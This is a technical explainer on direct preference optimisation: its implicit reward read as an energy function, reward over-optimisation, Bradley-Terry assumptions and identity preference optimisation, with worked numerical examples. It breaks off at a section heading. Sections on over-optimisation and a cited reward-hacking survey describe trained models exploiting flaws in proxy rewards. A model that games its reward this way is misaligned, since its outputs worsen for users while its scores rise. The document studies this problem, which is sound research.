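# The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation: whether it is an energy function, and what that says about over-optimisation

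## Background: training on preferences, and energy functions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to the usual method, in which developers trained a second network, a reward model, to score responses and then trained the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the responses people chose relative to those they rejected.

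DPO still has a reward, though. A response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a frozen copy from before the training, multiplied by a constant. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward, and subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often miss this and think DPO trains only a policy.

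The implicit reward also looks much like an energy function, which machine learning borrowed from physics. An energy function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with lower numbers for likelier outcomes. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, state that the implicit reward is an energy with the sign reversed. The question is in what sense that is true, and whether it explains anything about how DPO behaves.

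When developers train a language model against a reward model for too long, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. This failure, known as over-optimisation, happens because the reward model is imperfect and the training exploits its mistakes. DPO has no separate reward model, yet *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained with DPO and related methods degrade in much the same way once training has moved them far enough from their starting point. If the implicit reward is an energy, it has a value for every response the model could write, including the vast majority that no annotator ever saw, and those values may cause the degradation. If it resembles an energy only in notation, the degradation must have another cause.

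### The three-stage pipeline

A language model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. It builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

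DPO shortens a pipeline called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this pipeline to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's general text predictor, into the instruction-following InstructGPT, and they describe each stage in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Later stages start from this fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, which is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

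Next comes the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In each pair, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer and trained it to put out a single number, r(x, y). To connect that number to choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

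P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the better-scored response, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. In a test with several reward models, each correctly predicted about 72 per cent of the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on, and about 70 per cent of other people's. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so a reward model could not have learned much more from them.

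Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs no new human labels. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in this case proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E[·] is an average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy π generates for them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

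A prompt with only two possible responses shows the trade-off. Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, let the reference model give A a probability of 0.2, and set β to 1. A policy that matches the reference model scores 0.2. One that always answers A gets a reward of 1 but a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, for moving away from the reference model, so it scores −0.61. The best policy gives A a probability of about 0.4 and scores roughly 0.3. With β at 0.1, always answering A scores 0.84, and the best policy gives A a probability of nearly 1.

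Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, so the policy should stay close to them, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

DPO combines the last two stages, because the policy that maximises this objective has a known form from which we can recover the reward. Developers still use DPO, at different points in the pipeline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes it as a way to add capability beyond what supervised fine-tuning provides, while *Thomson* (2026) places it before reinforcement learning, as a way to prepare the policy with much less compute. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Ministral 3* (2026) describe an online version that runs after reinforcement learning and trains on the model's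 own fresh responses.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model stands in for human preferences, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Measuring this effect requires comparing the reward model's score with real preferences at many points during optimisation, which takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both its score and the gold model's.

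They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. Both showed the same pattern: the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Over-optimisation is the stretch after the peak, where further optimisation against the proxy lowers the gold score.

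Larger proxies withstood optimisation better, as did proxies trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the proxy sets the limit, rather than the size of the policy.

The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. Its effect was therefore much like that of stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods, though a fair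 one within a single method.

Independent random error in the proxy may not be enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the gold score plus such an error, choosing the responses with the highest proxy scores partly selects for positive errors, so the gold score is lower than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues analysed this case, with normally distributed gold scores and errors that are either normal or small, and found that the gold score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. In their experiments, however, the gold score eventually fell. So either the errors follow some other distribution, or the proxy is systematically wrong about the responses that optimisation favours.

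The gold model is also a learned model with errors of its own, and the experiment measures how far one model drifts from another. It is therefore good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence about where the peak would lie for human judges. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that extra preference data helps little, because the highest achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only about 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested. The same pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. Their theory implies that the KL budget, the amount the policy is allowed to move, should grow only with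 the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policy, so the results concern how far a proxy can raise the gold score, not how the score changes during training.

Drawing this kind of plot for DPO requires first deciding what the proxy is. The implicit reward is the natural candidate, so it matters what kind of object it is.

### Energy functions

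An energy function E assigns a number to every possible outcome, and those numbers define a probability distribution:

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E(y)) over all outcomes.

Low energy means high probability. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. When the distribution depends on a prompt x, so do the energy and the partition function, which become E(x, y) and Z(x).

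If outcome A has an energy of 0 and outcome B has an energy of 1, their weights, exp(−E), are 1 and 0.368, so Z is 1.368 and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both energies multiplies the weights and Z by the same factor, exp(−5), so the probabilities don't change. Energies therefore have no meaningful zero, and neither do the rewards in a reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula is this two-outcome distribution with minus the reward as the energy, so it also gives A a probability of 0.73 when A's reward is 1 higher than B's.

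Temperature controls how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities. With a temperature T, the weights become exp(−E/T). At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the example sharpen to 0.88 and 0.12, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.62 and 0.38. In the energy reading of preference training, β is the temperature, which fits the earlier case where a smaller β pushed the policy almost entirely onto one response.

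So far every outcome started out level. Often there is already a decent distribution to build on, a base distribution p_0, and the energy only has to correct it:

p(y) = p_0(y) exp(−E(y)) / Z.

An energy in this role is a residual energy, which measures a change from the base distribution. If the energies stay at 0 for A and 1 for B, and the base distribution gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, the weights are 0.2 and 0.294, Z is 0.494, and the probabilities are about 0.40 and 0.60. The probability of A has doubled and that of B has dropped by a quarter, but B is still likelier although its energy is higher. Subtracting log p_0(y) from a residual energy always gives an ordinary one, as Dai and Du point out, so the two forms cover the same distributions. But anyone who reads a residual energy as a measure of how likely an outcome is would wrongly conclude here that A is likelier than B.

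The best policy for a reward of 1 on A and 0 on B, given earlier, had the same probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The energies here are the negatives of those rewards, shifted by one. Dai and Du give the general rule that, under a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, the best policy is a residual energy model with the reference model as its base.

Residual energy functions were used with language models before DPO. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) multiplies the probabilities of a fixed language model by exp(−E), where E scores a whole piece of text. The idea grew out of work on classifiers that distinguish human writing from machine writing. According to the paper, energy-based models had seen little use in text because sampling from them and training them by maximum likelihood are both intractable.

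Both difficulties come from Z. An ordinary language model never has to compute it, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one at each step, so the probabilities of whole responses do too. If those probabilities are multiplied by a factor that depends on the whole response, they may no longer add up to one. Normalising them requires dividing by Z, which is a sum over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of exactly 100 tokens.

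In principle, one can estimate Z by sampling instead, since it is the average of exp(−E(y)) over responses from the base distribution. In practice, rare responses can dominate that average. Suppose nearly all responses have energy 0, but one with a base probability of one in a million has energy −20. That response contributes about 485 to Z, and all the others together contribute 1. A sample of a thousand responses will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of 1.

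Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem. Both have the same Z(x), so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. The ratio therefore depends only on their base probabilities and the difference between their energies. A preference dataset consists of such pairs.

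## How a reward is read off two language models

DPO depends on that cancellation. Its derivation starts with the objective from the reinforcement learning stage, finds the policy that maximises it for any given reward, and then rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. The reference probabilities and rewards are given, and the other columns are calculated from them. Logarithms are natural, so log 2 is 0.693.

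| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| B | 0.25 | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 2 log 2 = 1.386 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

### The best policy for a given reward

The reward term and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so for a single prompt they fit under one average:

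E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm. That leaves the average of

log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)]).

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values (the weights in the table) add up to some number Z(x) instead of one. Dividing by Z(x) fixes that and gives

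π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y.

Written in terms of π*, the original objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy, and the objective's value there is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work and build on it.

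In the example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so Z is 2 and the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This policy scores log 2, or 0.693. The reference model scores 0.520, and always answering C scores 0 because the penalty of log 4 cancels C's reward.

The best policy leaves B's probability unchanged, even though B is better than A. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), and B's reward equals β log Z(x).

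### From the policy back to the reward

Computing π* from this formula is impractical because of Z(x), but the formula also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The unknown Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

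The probability that B is preferred to A is σ(0 + 0.693), or 2/3. For C over A, it is σ(0.693 + 0.693), or 4/5. The original rewards give the same probabilities. Here they depend on the two language models and β, without a separate reward model.

Nobody has π*, of course. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

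L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) substituted for the reward model's output. Each pair requires four numbers: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models. Two of them come from the frozen reference model, so developers can compute them once before training starts. Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at half. Training needs no fresh responses from the policy.

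Suppose the dataset compares each pair from A, B and C equally often. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero, every predicted preference is 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.693. At π* the loss is 0.591, and it can't go lower because people disagree about these responses, so no model can predict every choice.

### Which reward comes out

The implicit rewards in the table are each 0.693 lower than the original rewards, but the two sets are equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, which means they differ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. They also give the same best policy, because the shift multiplies Z and all the weights by the same factor. Preferences can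 therefore identify a reward only up to such a shift, which is enough to find the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one whose partition function is 1. The implicit rewards in the example satisfy this condition, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. DPO can therefore represent every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, even though it uses only rewards of this form.

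Because each prompt has its own shift, implicit rewards aren't comparable across prompts. A response with an implicit reward of 0.7 may be worse than a response to another prompt whose implicit reward is 0.2. For any prompt, though, an implicit reward of zero means that the policy and the reference model assign the response the same probability.

The formula also assigns a reward to any pair of language models, whether or not anyone trained them on preferences. The policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, because putting β log(π_θ/π_ref) into the formula for π* gives back π_θ. This is true even halfway through training, or for a model trained on shuffled labels. So the policy's optimality is no evidence that the reward is good. The reward is good only to the extent that it fits people's preferences, including on responses nobody compared.

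By the definition of KL divergence, the implicit reward averaged over the policy's own responses equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model (0.173 in the example). This average rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference model, whether its responses get better or worse.

### What the derivation needs

Rafailov and colleagues' proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. If π_ref(y|x) is zero, π*(y|x) is zero too, however high the reward. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every token a positive probability, but a very unlikely response still needs a high reward. With β at 0.1, a response with a reference probability of exp(−100) needs a reward about 10 above β log Z(x) for the best policy to give it most of the probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 10 between two responses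 means that people almost always prefer the higher-reward one.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so they may be unable to represent π*, the policy DPO would otherwise recover. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the implicit reward, among those the network can represent, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. The learned policy therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

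Their example of how this can go wrong has three responses, P, Q and R, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Since θ is its only parameter, it can't make P more likely without making Q less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between P and R, DPO raises θ because people prefer P to R, and Q becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward. With β at 10, θ settles near 0.1 and the probabilities become roughly 0.37 for P, 0.30 for Q and 0.33 for R. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.97.

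Unlimited, perfectly accurate labels don't help here. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would move θ the other way, and so would DPO if the data compared all three pairs equally often. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly shows that when the policy can't represent the optimum, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy available, while DPO may not, even if it collects new comparisons during training. It is hard to tell from a one-parameter policy how much this matters for a network with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues' analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default.

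Finally, DPO needs enough data to show how often people prefer one response to another. In the example, B beats A in two comparisons out of three, and the loss has its minimum at π* only if it also includes the comparison that A wins. Many datasets record a single verdict per pair. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) warn against treating one person's choice as unanimous, because the best policy for a unanimous preference makes the preferred response infinitely more likely than the rejected one. Many similar pairs with one label each can still convey the true rates, provided the model generalises across them and doesn't memorise each label. A dataset that reports only the majority's choice loses these rates. The comparisons must also connect all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, or several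 policies will fit equally well.

### Whether the reference model must already agree with people

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides a further assumption. According to their theorem, DPO and reinforcement learning optimise the same objective if and only if π* makes the preferred response in every training pair likelier than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this requires

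log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β.

The condition fails when the reference model gives the preferred response so much less probability than the rejected one that the difference in reward can't make up for it. DPO would then optimise a different objective, and the loss curve would not show it.

We can test this in the three-response example by lowering B's reward to log 1.5, about 0.405, so that people prefer B to A 60 per cent of the time. The weights become 0.5, 0.375 and 1, Z is 1.875, and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.267, B 0.2 and C 0.533. B is now 0.75 times as likely as A, although more people prefer B. The reward raised this ratio from 0.5 in the reference model, but not above 1. Yang and colleagues' condition fails for this pair, and if their theorem is right, DPO should give a ratio other than 0.75.

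Let h be the implicit reward of B minus that of A. B wins 60 of every 100 comparisons between them and A wins 40, so the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(h) − 0.4 log σ(−h).

Its slope is σ(h) − 0.6, which is zero only at h = log 1.5. With β at 1, the ratio of B to A is then 1.5 times its value in the reference model, or 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. DPO therefore gives the same ratio as reinforcement learning. Comparisons with C don't change this, because π* matches those preference rates too.

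Chen and colleagues prove the general version. If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, the optimum of either method satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

The formula holds regardless of which response the reference model favours. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) reach the same optimum for preferences that follow from graded scores, also without requiring the reference model to rank the responses in a particular order.

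The mistake in Yang and colleagues' proof is the step from a failed condition to a different objective. They start from π*, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and observe that the loss falls. But it falls only on the comparisons that B won, and rises on the 40 per cent that A won. Moving h from 0.405 to 0.6 lowers the loss on B's wins from 0.511 to 0.437 and raises it on A's wins from 0.916 to 1.037, so the average rises from 0.673 to 0.677.

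That step doesn't use the failed condition, either. The same shift would lower the loss on C's wins over A, where the condition holds and π* makes C twice as likely as A. If the argument were sound, DPO and reinforcement learning would never agree, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. However the reference model ranks the pair, the two methods have the same optimum if both outcomes are counted, and DPO pushes the gap towards infinity if only the wins of y_w are counted. The "if and only if" therefore doesn't hold. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues grant that the substitution into the Bradley-Terry model is always valid, and rest their argument on DPO's optimum being an infinite gap. That gap comes from one-sided labels, and a reward model trained on the same labels would have it too.

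DPO's optimum raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model, but the rejected response may still be more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning has the same limitation. In the changed example, the implicit reward ranks B above A, so the pair would count as correct in a test of the implicit reward, even though the model would produce A more often than B.

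Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5 per cent of pairs with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a β of 0.1. But their average difference in reward was only 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people prefer the better response just 50.5 per cent of the time, so the rewards were probably on some other scale. Length also complicates the count, because every extra token lowers a response's probability, and the reference model may disfavour a preferred response just for being longer. Correcting the scale wouldn't remove the problem, though, since at this β a 73 per cent preference shifts the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by 10, and the standard deviation of that log ratio in the reference model was nearly 47.

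Chen and colleagues' figures are much lower. The four openly available models they examined made the preferred response likelier in only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs. They also used the shares of raters on each side to work out how these models would rank pairs if training had reached the optimum. For a middling choice of β, the preferred response would be likelier in 93 to 99 per cent of pairs. This estimate may be too high, because they treated unanimous votes by a limited number of raters as near-certain preferences. Training had therefore stopped far short of the optimum, and the optimum itself doesn't explain most of the wrong rankings.

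Chen and colleagues' own DPO runs fit that explanation. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum. They show that DPO corrects a ranking only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. With β at 0.1 and c at 50, the loss must fall from 0.693 at the start of training to below 0.007.

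A poor reference model hurts DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of their data, then used the resulting models as references for DPO on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses, DPO won between 15 and 17 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length. Their own variant of DPO, which requires the preferred response to win by an extra margin, won between 24 and 28 per cent. They ran no reinforcement learning from the same damaged models, so the experiment can't show that DPO failed to reach a policy that reinforcement learning would have reached. The results fit the simpler explanation that an objective is flawed if it penalises moving away from a bad reference model.

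## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward modelling, so it inherits any errors in how the formula describes people. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that even when the formula is wrong, DPO and the three-stage pipeline both optimise for the best policy under whichever reward best fits the comparisons. The proof requires that a best-fitting reward exists, but for some datasets none does. For others, a great many rewards fit equally well.

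### One score per response

The model gives each response a single score, and the difference between two responses' scores must determine the preference between them. In the running example, B beats A at odds of 2 to 1 and C beats B at the same odds, so C must beat A at 4 to 1. In logarithms, the two gaps of 0.693 add up to 1.386. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general condition that, for any three responses, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must sum to zero. If every triple satisfies this condition, some set of scores reproduces all the preferences exactly.

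Now suppose that people prefer A to C two times out of three, and nothing else changes. The preferences run in a circle, and the log-odds around it sum to 2.08, so no scores fit exactly. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores, and the policy stays at the reference model. The loss stays at 0.693, although a predictor that fits each pair separately would reach 0.637.

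No single response is best here, but some policies are still better than others. The reference model answers A half the time, and a policy that always answers B would beat it in 54 per cent of comparisons. No policy can beat an even mixture of the three responses more than half the time. Such a mixture is a Nash equilibrium, and some successors to DPO aim to find one. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) credits Calandriello and colleagues with showing that one of these methods does so by having the model compete against itself.

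Preferences can also break the condition without forming a cycle. Suppose people prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, each two times out of three. The ranking is consistent, but the log-odds don't add up, because the first two rates require people to prefer C to A four times out of five. The best fit predicts 61.5 per cent for B over A and for C over B, and 71.8 per cent for C over A, while the true figure is 66.7 per cent for all three.

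A larger network can't fix this. Wills and colleagues give an upper bound on how far DPO's lowest achievable loss lies above that of an unrestricted predictor. One term in the bound shrinks as the network grows. Another depends only on the preferences and is proportional to the average squared violation over random triples. They also prove that the violation puts a lower bound on the loss, provided that neither the preferences nor the predictions come too close to certainty. They leave estimating the violation from data to future work, so the theorem doesn't give the size of this lower bound for any real dataset.

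How developers build a dataset can determine whether the Bradley-Terry model holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that it holds exactly if the preferred response is drawn from one distribution and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. The score of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, which is the same form as DPO's implicit reward. The draws are not independent when, for example, someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

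Pukdee and colleagues also ran a synthetic test on two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that follows the Bradley-Terry model and one that doesn't. With about 131,000 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points where the model held and 6.6 points where it didn't. More data therefore brings training closer to the best-fitting scores, but those scores may not predict the preferences well.

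### The logistic link

Even if each item has a single score, the logistic function may be the wrong way to turn scores into probabilities. An older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, uses the normal distribution instead. The choice hardly matters for close contests. If B beats A and C beats B two times out of three, the logistic function gives C an 80.0 per cent chance of beating A, and the normal distribution gives 80.6 per cent. But if both rates are 90 per cent, the logistic function predicts that A will beat C about once in 82 comparisons, and the normal distribution about once in 190.

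The logistic function also turns small differences in preference into large differences in reward when preferences are near certainty. Raising a preference from 50 to 73 per cent widens the reward gap by about 1, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.6 per cent. Azar and colleagues object that the training objective then gives as much incentive for the second improvement as for the first. They give an example with four responses, one of which beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. Another beats one rival 99 per cent of the time but the other two only 25 per cent of the time. They report that DPO chose this less consistent response when the reference model was uniform and β was 0.1.

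The logistic function alone can't produce that result. When a dataset compares every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. Over three comparisons, the steady winner has 2.25 expected wins and the erratic one has 1.49, so DPO's optimum favours the steady winner. The reported choice probably comes from uneven sampling, or from training that stopped short of the optimum. The objection about incentives near certainty still holds, and the problem is more severe when a preference is unanimous.

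### One population of raters

A preference of 67 per cent can mean that everyone is somewhat unsure, or that two thirds of people are certain and the rest are certain of the opposite. The Bradley-Terry model treats these two cases alike. Azar and colleagues define the true preference as an average over raters, and this average can have properties that no individual rater's preferences have.

The cycle described above, for instance, can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of the raters rank the responses C, B, A from best to worst, another third rank them B, A, C, and the rest rank them A, C, B, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one. According to Wills and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Dong and colleagues traces part of the error in reward learning to cycles of this kind.

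Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose B over A 95 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 2.9 in B's favour, and the other 40 per cent choose A 99.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 6.9 in A's favour. B wins 57 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so DPO raises B's probability relative to A's. Averaged over raters, though, A's reward is higher by about 1. Whether this average means anything is debatable, since it assumes that one person's reward points are worth as much as another's. But anyone who reads the implicit reward as average satisfaction makes the same assumption, and here would also get the sign wrong. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons would also give B the higher reward.

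### Finite differences in reward

The logistic function reaches 100 per cent only at an infinite reward gap, so one-sided labels push the gap towards infinity. Suppose B wins every recorded comparison with A, and let h again be B's implicit reward minus A's. The loss on each comparison falls from 0.693 at the start of training to 0.313 at h = 1, 0.049 at h = 3 and 0.00005 at h = 10, and it keeps falling as h grows, without reaching a minimum.

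When B always wins, the coefficient β no longer limits how far the policy can move. If B wins only two comparisons out of three, h stops at 0.693, and β determines how far the policy must move to reach that value. At β = 1 the ratio of B's probability to A's doubles, and at β = 10 it rises by 7 per cent. If B always wins, a larger β still means less movement for any given h, but h can grow without limit. Azar and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy then gives A a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

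Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though people rarely agree completely. If people prefer B 80 per cent of the time, five comparisons will all go to B about one time in three. If each pair is compared only once, the sample is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that an even more common problem is responses that never win, which will occur when there are many possible responses and few comparisons. DPO's optimum gives them zero probability.

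Azar and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't reach this infinite optimum in practice, because developers regularise it and its rewards stay moderate. The reinforcement learning stage then weighs the KL penalty against finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it loses this accidental protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

To test the argument, they used DPO to train a small policy on three comparisons, one for each pair of three responses, all consistent with a single ranking. Within 18,000 steps, the policy converged to always giving the top-ranked response, for every value of β they tried. It had a separate parameter for each response, so what it learned from one pair could not moderate what it learned from another, whereas in a language model it can. The experiment shows which policy minimises the loss, but it is weaker evidence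 of how far a large model moves towards that policy in one pass through its data.

Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the policy that generated the data. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two of them can't grow without limit. Their derivation ends in a squared loss for each pair,

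[log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β)]².

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the expression inside the square by β, so the loss is lowest when the preferred response's implicit reward is exactly 1/2 higher than the rejected response's. A larger or smaller gap raises the loss.

The target follows from the win rates. If B always beats A and the data contain both equally often, B wins three quarters of its comparisons with a randomly drawn response (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and A wins one quarter, a difference of 1/2. In the running example, the reference model makes B half as likely as A, so the ratio of B's probability to A's is 0.5. IPO raises this ratio to 0.82 at β = 1, to 74 at β = 0.1, and to only 0.53 at β = 10. So β controls the policy again, even when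 the verdicts are unanimous.

However, IPO no longer estimates the Bradley-Terry reward, even where that model is right. When B wins two comparisons out of three, the wins pull the gap towards 1/2 and the losses pull it towards −1/2, so it settles at 1/6 instead of the Bradley-Terry value of 0.693. This isn't an error, because IPO maximises a different quantity, but it means that IPO's optimum is no longer the policy that reinforcement learning would find with the true reward.

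### Comparisons that connect every response

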